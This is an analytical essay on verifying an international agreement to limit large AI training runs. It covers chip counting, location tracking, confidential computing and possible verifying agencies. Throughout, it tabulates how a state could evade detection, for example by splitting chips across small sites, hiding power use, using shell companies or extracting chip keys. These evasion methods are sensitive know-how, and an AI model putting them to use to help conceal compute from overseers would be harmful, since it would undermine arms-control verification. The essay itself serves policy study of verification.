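On paper, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days:

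10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million

A state could perform 10^26 operations with about 29,000 chips in 100 days, or 8,000 in a year, if each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand chips would need about 290 days at that rate, or 116 days at full speed.

At Baker's figure of $30,000 per H100, 29,000 chips would cost about $870 million. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, so 29,000 would need about 35 megawatts. A single site of that size is hard to hide, but the state could divide the chips among smaller ones. The table combines these figures with ratings of how useful three methods would be to foreign Verifiers, taken from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft).

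| How the state divides the chips | Power at each site | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 29,000 | 35 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 3 sites of about 10,000 | 12 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 29 sites of 1,000 | 1.2 MW | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 290 sites of 100 | 0.12 MW | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

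The ratings are the drafters' own estimates and are not based on trials. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, but that searching for data centres might work if the relevant sites held more than 50,000. Even the undivided run would use between 5,000 and 50,000 chips.

Dividing a training run among sites makes it less efficient, because the chips have to exchange model updates over slower connections. Researchers are reducing this penalty by making the exchanges less frequent. Scher and Thiergart describe a run split over 20 sites at 30 percent extra cost, which a government determined to cheat could easily afford. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a 30 percent penalty would mean using about 8,700 more chips or training for 130 days instead of 100.

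Detection by power use will also get harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the 35-megawatt run would need only 8.5 megawatts after three years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, reproducing the same model would then take about 0.3 megawatts, which is too little to stand out anywhere.

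### What states can find out without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper that lists ten methods. A state can use the first five without permission from the state it suspects. The next three are kinds of inspection, which need that state's consent, and the last two need changes to the chips.

| Method | What it can establish | How a state might evade it | When it could start |
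|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat imagery | A large building with heavy cooling | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water | Now |
| Energy monitoring | A site that uses as much power as a large cluster | Put the cluster inside a power station | Now |
| Customs data | More chips entering a country than its declared sites need | Make chips at home or use old ones | Now |
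| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of chips | Buy through shell companies | Now |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Keep the staff small and isolated | Now |
| Data centre inspections | The number and type of chips at a known site | Hide hardware or doctor the logs | Now, with consent |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory could make | Build a secret factory | Now, with consent |
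| AI developer inspections | The code and safeguards a developer uses | Move the work to an unregistered organisation | Now, with consent |
| Chip location tracking | Where a chip is | Alter the chip or fake its location | After more research |
| Chip-based reporting | Use of a chip that breaks the rules | Alter the chip's built-in software | After more research |

Satellite images work best as a check on what a state has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses them to check declarations about nuclear sites and to plan its inspections. An image can show that a declared data centre has doubled in size, but not whether an ordinary-looking one contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that over 80 percent of the industry's power went to work other than AI. A state could therefore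 hide 5,000 chips in an existing building without any construction that would show up in satellite images.

Power records can give an upper limit on the computation at a site, because the electricity supply limits how much a given type of chip can do. But a Verifier would have to know that the electricity went to chips. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use amounts comparable to data centres, so the MIRI draft suggests inspecting every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into one. Some power also never reaches a public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

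Customs and sales records track the chips themselves, so splitting chips among small sites does less to hide them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, C4ADS, an American non-profit organisation, examined trade from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along smuggling routes towards China, enough to buy about 450 H100s. The MIRI draft estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If that estimate is roughly right, the shipments C4ADS identified are a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, which is under investigation and denies wrongdoing.

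Financial intelligence might identify the buyer. Banks already report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and Wasil and colleagues describe a report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. An order for $870 million of chips should attract attention, but a state can spread it over many companies and years, and can tell its own banks not to report anything.

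Whistleblowers may be the most useful source for small sites. The bank Merrill Lynch settled a case over its misuse of customers' money for $415 million in 2016, and the three whistleblowers who revealed the misuse shared $83 million. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would similarly reward people who report chip smuggling. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and credible reports would have to trigger an investigation within 60 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

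Rewards work less well against a government, because it will not fine itself and may imprison the informant. Baker concludes that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. In a made-up example, suppose 500 people know about a secret site and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 92 percent. It falls to 22 percent if only 50 people know, and to 39 percent if 500 people know but each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting. In practice, people's decisions are not independent, since the arrest of one informant frightens the rest. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing staff regularly, so that employees with something to report do not have to seek out an inspector.

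### Counting with the host's consent

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to count chips that needs no new technology. Each country declares its AI data centres and enters the owner and location of every chip in a registry, which is updated whenever a chip is sold or moved. Inspectors then visit, check a random sample of the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. They think a registry could be working in less than a year, given the political will.

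Random sampling greatly reduces the number of chips inspectors need to check. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them to a hidden site. An inspector picks 100 entries from the registry at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − 0.029)^100, or about 95 percent.

A missing chip would not prove cheating, because honest operators also lose things. If carelessness alone left one chip in 200 missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip 39 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 would better distinguish cheating from carelessness, with about 29 chips missing in the case of cheating and 5 in the case of carelessness.

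The sample only works if the operator cannot fetch the missing chips before the inspector arrives. Inspectors therefore need to arrive at short notice or monitor the site continuously. In arms control, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice, and the START I treaty provided for continuous monitoring at certain sites. The chips also need identifiers that nobody can transfer to a cheaper device. Nuclear inspectors use numbered seals that show tampering, and similar seals on server cabinets would reduce the number of cabinets inspectors had to open.

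New chips are easier to track than old ones because the Verifier can start at the factory. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines would give a rough limit on its output. If a factory could have made 500,000 chips and its owner had registered 400,000, inspectors could ask about the difference of 100,000. They would also have to track chips until they are destroyed. The MIRI draft would have governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere.

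Under the draft's timetable, authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years. Since most AI chips are in a few large facilities, this order would cover most of them quickly. The first-day target is ambitious, however, and governments could meet it only if they had already located the large sites. Owners who knew the date in advance would also have time to move chips out.

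All the methods described so far, from satellites to seals, could start with existing equipment. The main obstacle to counting chips is consent, because inspectors would need to enter buildings full of commercial and military secrets, although counting chips reveals much less than reading the code that runs on them. Baker considers declarations of who owns chips far less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use them. Declarations of use are also harder to verify, because inspectors would have to check computations without exposing secrets.

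### Chips that report where they are

Location tracking could reduce the need for visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The server measures the time for the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can together narrow down the chip's location. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

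Someone who extracts the chip's key can install it in another computer at the approved location, which then answers while the real chip works elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's research warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Scher and Thiergart think new chips with better protection would take at least two years. A separate secure processor, sealed in an enclosure with the existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit, and the existing chips would have to be found first.

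Baker estimates that replacing insecure chips instead would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s. Even the next generation of chips may not be secure enough, Baker argues, because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' hardware.

Nvidia already has a weaker version in use. Its Fleet Intelligence software collects data from chips and can estimate where they are. When it appeared in 2025, customers could decline to install it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to reduce smuggling much. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use the software to show American export-control officials where their chips were. Nvidia will also inspect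 chips at customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. That is a useful trial, but Baker cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect or exactly how it would verify locations. The software can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only on Nvidia's two newest generations, which do not include the H100.

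American law may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House of Representatives committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not make location-tracking technology compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

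The chip industry's trade association had called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both claims could be true, because tracking might work against smugglers but fail against an intelligence agency.

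The March version of the Chip Security Act accepts "periodic" audits at the customer's site as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company can move the evidence if it knows when auditors are coming. She admits to having no legal experience, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

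Even a strict version would be only a partial model for a treaty. It covers chips that leave the United States, but a treaty would also have to cover the much larger number that stay there. China is unlikely to accept location data that an American company collects and reports to American officials, and the United States would have the same objection to a system run by Huawei. Both countries would need a design their engineers could examine and some assurance that the factory had added nothing to it.

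A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A company can rent computing power in another country without importing any hardware. The United States began to restrict this practice with new rules in November 2026.

### What the count would miss

Chips sold before an agreement are the largest gap in any count. If the MIRI draft's estimate of smuggled H100s is right, those chips would be enough for between 3 and 34 simultaneous runs of the size in the example clause. Chips sold before an agreement will become a smaller share of the world's total as factories make more, but the draft points out that the danger depends on their absolute number. Sales records, amnesties and payments for surrendered chips could recover some of them. None of these would work well on chips that a government itself was hiding.

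Smuggling would also continue after an agreement. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A treaty would give countries that had agreed to count chips more reason to help each other catch smugglers, but it would also make uncounted chips more valuable to anyone trying to cheat.

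Gaming graphics cards are a less urgent problem. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that people can pool large numbers of them, and Scher and Thiergart worry that developers might eventually do the same to train AI models. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice a large-scale attempt. A registry of every gamer's computer would seriously invade privacy and would probably still miss many. It seems better to leave these cards out until somebody shows that a large training run on them is practical.

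Military sites are harder to inspect because governments have legitimate reasons to keep inspectors out. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities for this reason, and prefer tracking chips to searching buildings. If the Verifier has accounted for nearly every chip elsewhere, it has less need to enter a classified data centre. But armed forces will want their own AI chips, which would be in places inspectors could not visit.

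As a compromise, each party could keep a fixed number of chips outside the inspections. With 5,000 exempt chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months, which might be slow enough to deter cheating. Adding 24,000 smuggled chips would cut that to 100 days, so the exemption would be safe only if the count of all other chips were reliable. The exemption would also have to shrink as algorithms improved, though the armed forces would probably want a larger one.

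## How computations could be checked without exposing secrets

A complete count of a country's chips would not show whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to train an undisclosed model. According to Baker, a Verifier that has found the chips must still establish that the operator described its declared work accurately, that this work followed the rules, and that the same machines did no other substantial work. The system is only about as good as the weakest of these checks, because a cheater will target that one.

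For the example clause, the Verifier would need answers to four questions. The records that contain the answers also contain secrets.

| What the Verifier must learn | Records that would show it | What the Prover wants to hide in them |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of work was it? | Code and activity logs | Algorithms, customers' data, military uses |
| How large was it? | Records of chip use | How efficient the developer's methods are |
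| Which model did it produce? | Weights saved during and after training | The model itself |
| Which reviews and tests did it pass? | The safety case and test results | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |

### Three building blocks

A cryptographic commitment lets a Prover fix a piece of data now and reveal it later, without being able to alter it in between. The Prover puts the data through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string. If the file is easy to guess, the Prover adds a random number before hashing it, so that the Verifier can't identify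 the file by trying likely candidates.

A developer could hash its safety case in March and give the Verifier the hash. Anyone who sees the document in June can hash it again and compare the two hashes to confirm that the developer hasn't changed it. But a match does not show that the safety case was true or, if the developer also hashed code, that the chips ran that code.

Confidential computing is a hardware feature that hides data from a machine's owner while the machine processes it. Suppose a Verifier has 500 secret test questions and a Prover has a secret model. Their engineers agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Each side sends its data encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only for that program. The chip then signs the result with a key stored in the hardware, which confirms that it ran the agreed program. The Prover never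 sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on the answers, and the Verifier never sees the model's weights. Baker reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

The remaining method is to rerun a random sample of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. With one copy and the data that came next, another computer can repeat that stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next copy. If a run has 10,000 such stretches and the developer has misreported 1 percent of them, repeating 300 at random would expose at least one false stretch about 95 percent of the time, using 3 percent of the run's computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 checks would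 catch misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence, however much data the cluster handles.

Rerunning a calculation may not give exactly the same result, because the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds and rounds numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a company's clients rerun recorded blocks of fine-tuning and inference. The stored data must match its hash exactly, but the system accepts small numerical differences in the new results. Baker warns that a Prover might also submit results it never computed, so a Verifier would need further tests to catch invented records.

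### A check from start to finish

Harack and colleagues, who wrote their report for an AI governance group at Oxford, combine these methods in a scheme with two data centres. The Prover's own data centre does the work and records commitments. A neutral data centre, which the parties build, maintain and guard together, does the checking. The scheme is general, but for the example clause it might go like this:

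1. The developer commits to its safety case, its training code and the amount of compute it plans to use. Reviewers examine the safety case, then sign and date the commitment.
2. Inspectors from both sides compare the equipment in the Prover's data centre with an agreed design. Cameras and other sensors then watch for changes.
3. During the run, the data centre produces commitments to the code, the data and successive versions of the model. The Verifier receives only these strings.
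4. The Prover sends the real data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. Computers there decrypt it, hash it and compare the results with the earlier strings.
5. An agreed program checks that the review came before the run, that the code and the amount of compute match the plan, and that a sample of the training gives the same results when repeated.
6. The neutral data centre releases the verdict and nothing else.

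A verdict of "compliant" would show the Verifier that the run matched a plan reviewers had examined, but not that they had judged the plan well. No program can reliably judge a safety case, so people would still have to read it. Any foreign reviewers could read it inside the neutral data centre, but Baker notes that confidentiality is harder to maintain with human testers than with fixed programs.

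The check also has to cover work the developer has declared as something else, because a developer could divide one large run into a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues think that testing a random selection of small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt to hide a run. If 1 percent of a data centre's jobs belonged to a hidden run, checking 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of including one of them, provided the program could recognise a piece of a larger run.

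Harack and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which the hardware locks a finished model with one key from each side until the check is over. The developer could not use the model until then, so it would have a strong reason to clear up any discrepancy. But a rival government could delay the model by withholding its key. If the agreement collapsed while the model was locked, the developer would presumably have to train it again. Such a lock would come close to giving foreigners a veto over a run, which the example clause does not give them.

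### In the chip or on the network

The scheme has two variants, which differ in how the Prover's data centre produces its commitments. In one, the AI chips produce them, using the confidential computing features that leading chips already have. In the other, new network equipment hashes the data as it passes.

Using the chips would be quicker to start and would give the most direct view of what they compute, but both sides would have to trust the chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Taking apart a sample of chips would not verify the rest, because nobody can prove that the others are identical. Adding better security features would mean waiting years for new chips.

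Network equipment can be much simpler. An older factory could make it, perhaps with both governments watching, and engineers from each side could then inspect it. Harack and colleagues think it might take as little as several months of focused work to produce and install such devices, though they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sets out a detailed design in which devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the Verifier. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, would give the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier, so the Prover could confirm that nothing but the hashes had left. Each side could therefore monitor the other's processors without having to trust them. The designers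 expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested the hardware. The design focuses on results that leave the data centre, so the Verifier would need other evidence, such as taps between the servers, to check work that stays inside.

States could use both variants at once. A cheat would then have to defeat the security of the chips and that of the network.

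### Six layers

Baker extends this idea to six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle do all of the verification, including the search for hidden data centres.

| Layer | What the Verifier would get from it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip computed | A flaw or hidden function in the chip |
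| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Traffic that the taps do not cover |
| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use, to compare with reruns of declared work | A violation smaller than the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff who lie convincingly |
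| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted communications | Good counterintelligence |

The layers are meant to be largely independent because they fail for different reasons. A defect in a chip does not affect a power meter, and neither a faulty chip nor a faulty meter stops an engineer from reporting a violation. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were unrelated, fewer than 2 percent of violations would get past all six. But a small, loyal team might defeat all three layers that depend on people, and both kinds of external device may rely on the same trusted computers to analyse their data. If the layers within each of those groups failed together, the six layers would protect no better than three independent ones, and 12.5 percent of violations would get through.

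The layers can also protect one another. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker that many employees would normally know about a secret change to a chip's design, because it needs several approvals. Automation could weaken this protection for AI development itself. Baker counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but notes that fewer people may be needed as AI does more of the work.

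Baker interviewed 18 experts, in fields from computer security to international relations. They looked for errors and omissions or answered narrow technical questions, so the interviews don't show how many of them think six layers would work. Their most useful comments were about chip security, and most were discouraging. One recalled that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. These modules are components dedicated to protecting secrets such as keys. Another said it was "very difficult" to convince hardware companies that security may reduce performance. Six interviewees still thought that such modules would improve security, and Baker found that leading AI chips lacked them.

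### What exists and what remains untested

Cryptographic commitments are the most mature of these techniques, since they use hash functions and encryption, which already protect much of the internet. Nvidia also sells chips that support confidential computing, Hopper and the newer Blackwell, and two tests in 2026 measured how much it slows Blackwell chips.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips by about 1 to 3 percent when it ran well-configured models and by 10 to 13 percent when it trained them. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found a slowdown of 13 to 27 percent when running models on the similar B300. Software seems to explain much of the difference. In both tests, the chips calculated at almost full speed, and most of the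 delay came from moving data between components. Yin and Wang removed more than half of one of the slowdowns they measured by changing a single setting. Both papers come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, so independent tests would be useful.

With the training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured, a 100-day run would take 11 to 15 days longer. That may be acceptable to a government that wants an agreement. But neither paper tested training across many machines, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that confidential checks of AI work still required research, partly because it found no support for using several chips together. The two tests show that groups of up to eight chips now work, which solves only part of that problem.

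Neither test shows that the protection would withstand an attack. Asad and Grunseid assumed it was secure and measured only its overhead. Yin and Wang found that a remote user still could not verify part of the network connecting the chips. Harack and colleagues add that Nvidia did not design the protection on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious limitation in a treaty, because the Prover owns the building and may have help from an intelligence agency.

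Work on sensors is at an earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 AI chip. A data centre with thousands of chips doing different jobs would be a much harder test. Baker expects that states could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

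The history of arms control is a reason to start work on verification equipment before there is a treaty. According to Harack and colleagues, work on the INF Treaty's verification equipment started years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it.

### Trust, cost and spying

Rival governments would have reason to distrust signed results from each other's chips, just as they would location reports, because the proof ultimately depends on the manufacturer. Network equipment that both sides can inspect works well for the Prover's data centre, but the neutral data centre also needs processors that both sides can trust. Baker suggests the Prover could convert its code to run on hardware the Verifier trusts. The Verifier could also imitate the Prover's chips in software, but one interviewee warned that this would multiply the cost by around 10,000, so it would be practical only for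 tiny samples.

Precision may be a bigger problem than price. The most accurate measurements might require a sensor on every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. Suppose a country has a million chips and its sensors can account for their work to within 5 percent (an invented figure). That margin could hide the output of 50,000 chips, more than enough for a secret run above the threshold in the example clause. Baker therefore recommends off-chip checks mainly where a small share of undeclared computation would not be a major concern. In a country with that many chips, sensors could only supplement other evidence under the example clause.

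A Prover will also worry that the Verifier's equipment contains hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker proposes that every party use the same simple, published designs, and that Provers scan the devices, take some apart and limit how much data they can send. If separate computers analyse the data, the Verifier could supply and operate them while the Prover controls everything that leaves the room.

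A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information. A terabyte of model weights contains about eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal a large model by collecting verdicts. But a few well-chosen questions might reveal whether a model had been trained on submarine data, so the parties would have to limit the number and subject of the questions as well as the length of the answers.

The neutral data centre would be an unusually attractive target because it would hold several countries' secrets in readable form. Harack and colleagues cite research that found few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks from the most capable attackers. They suggest publishing the designs and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The parties could also limit what a thief could take by sending only the samples that a check required.

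Armed forces would probably want more protection than this. Harack and colleagues propose research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor even after the military moved them to undisclosed locations. Nobody has shown that this would work, so an early agreement would probably need a small exemption for military chips.

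## Who could do the verifying

Whatever equipment the parties install, people still have to run the neutral data centre, interview staff and decide whether a missing chip is a violation or a clerical error. Under the example clause, someone must also review safety cases and check that no large run went ahead without a review. One body could do both jobs, but people who are good at judging safety cases may not know how to find a secret data centre.

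The table compares the five main candidates on four tests. Access means getting the evidence, and competence means understanding it. Independence means reporting honestly even when the developer or its government would prefer silence. Acceptability means that a rival government would admit the Verifier and believe its reports. The ratings are rough judgements for an agreement that includes the United States and China.

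| Candidate | Access | Competence | Independence | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | What the treaty grants, plus their own intelligence | High in the frontier countries | Free of the Prover, but with a stake in the verdict | Good between two states, poor among many |
| A new international agency | What the treaty grants | Depends on whom it can hire | Good, if no member controls it | Best for a large group of states |
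| Network of AI safety institutes | Some at home, little abroad | High but uneven | Each institute belongs to a government | Low while China is outside |
| Private or embedded evaluators | Very deep at companies that invite them, none elsewhere | High, but there are few of them | Weak while companies choose them | Low between the United States and China |
| Certified national regulators | Legal powers at home | Varies by country | Poor if the government itself is cheating | Easy to admit, hard to rely on |

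### Rival states checking each other

For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and finds that treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and similar national means of verification are in two-party treaties.

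This arrangement does well on competence, since the United States and China employ most of the people who have trained frontier models. It also makes the Verifier completely independent of the Prover. But a rival has its own interest in the result. American inspectors could help American companies by raising endless questions about a Chinese training run, and Chinese inspectors would have the same temptation. The example clause limits the damage because it gives foreigners no veto over a run.

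Giving inspectors access to a data centre is harder than it was at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. A missile is too big to leave a factory unnoticed, so inspectors could check the gate without seeing how missiles were built. A trained model can leave a data centre through a cable, and a qualified engineer could learn a great deal by looking around inside. The Prover would therefore be most reluctant to admit the best-qualified inspectors. Network devices that pass on only hashes are the nearest equivalent to inspections at the factory gate.

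Settling a dispute may sometimes require a person to look at the secret material itself. Harack and colleagues suggest restricting what these people can do afterwards, for example by banning them from working for any state or major AI company for several years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work for years at an isolated site that the Prover had checked. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases, but would keep it as an option for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement.

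Mutual inspection also becomes unmanageable as more states join, because each pair needs its own reciprocal arrangement. If all 33 countries with data centres able to train or run AI inspected each other, they would need 528 arrangements.

### What a new agency could copy

Treaties among many states use inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for two-party treaties, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A neutral secretariat saves members from organising hundreds of mutual inspections, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political. Three existing organisations show how such a secretariat might work.

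The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they have, and the agency checks these declarations using its own measurements, cameras and seals. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a complete ban on chemical weapons with about 100 inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles and visit ordinary chemical companies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear explosions with a system of 337 facilities. Its treaty has not entered into force, so it cannot yet send inspectors to the site of a suspected test.

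The idea of an "IAEA for AI" has many critics, who usually point out that chips are not uranium. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), sets the general analogy aside and examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one. It rates each on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and the time required, and discusses three in detail:

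- **A database of public information.** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts correct the automatic labels. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anybody's permission, so Krawec rates its feasibility as high.
- **Voluntary reports.** States can tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing new models, and could add summaries of compute use. Feasibility is medium because it depends on their goodwill.
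- **Itemised inventories.** Nuclear facilities must list all their material by type, quantity and place. The AI version would be a confidential list of every chip and server in a data centre. Feasibility is low because no international body has the power to demand it.

For the example clause, the easier tools are generally the less useful ones. A public database might reveal a large building site or a newly released model that nobody had reviewed, but by then the training would be over. The inventory would show a Verifier whether 29,000 chips had gone missing. Still, the easier tools would make the inventory more reliable. Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing what states declare, what inspectors find and what other sources show. If news reports and shipping records pointed to 50,000 chips at a site that had declared 30,000, inspectors would know where to go first.

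Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with institutions like the OPCW's, especially in how they involve industry, and monitoring like the CTBTO's. Their proposal came out of a research event at Uppsala University and appeared in June 2026. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a member asked.

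The most original part of the proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues is an automatic right to inspect. Governments tend not to demand challenge inspections of a country with a powerful protector, so an anomaly in the data would trigger the inspection and no government would have to make the accusation. The weakness is false alarms, because most sites that fail a single check may be complying with the agreement. An agency could make fewer unnecessary visits by asking for an explanation after the first alarm and sending inspectors only if the answer did not fit the data.

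Staffing may be a bigger problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits service to seven years. Harack and colleagues suggest barring people who see secrets from returning to industry, which would make recruitment even harder.

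However, the sums are small by industry standards. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a sixth of the price of 10,000 H100 chips. The difficulty would be persuading governments to pay international officials several times what their own ministers earn.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that AI inspectors would need to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas many arms inspectors only have to establish whether something is present. The example clause makes this easier because the agency would check that competent people had reviewed the safety case and could leave the judgement to them. But the agency would have to rewrite its procedures often, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

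An agency suits the many countries that could never by themselves inspect the United States or China. It is doubtful that those two would accept it, since Trump opposes global regulation and China wants a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. If the clause bound only those two countries, they might reasonably prefer to inspect each other.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital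 Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

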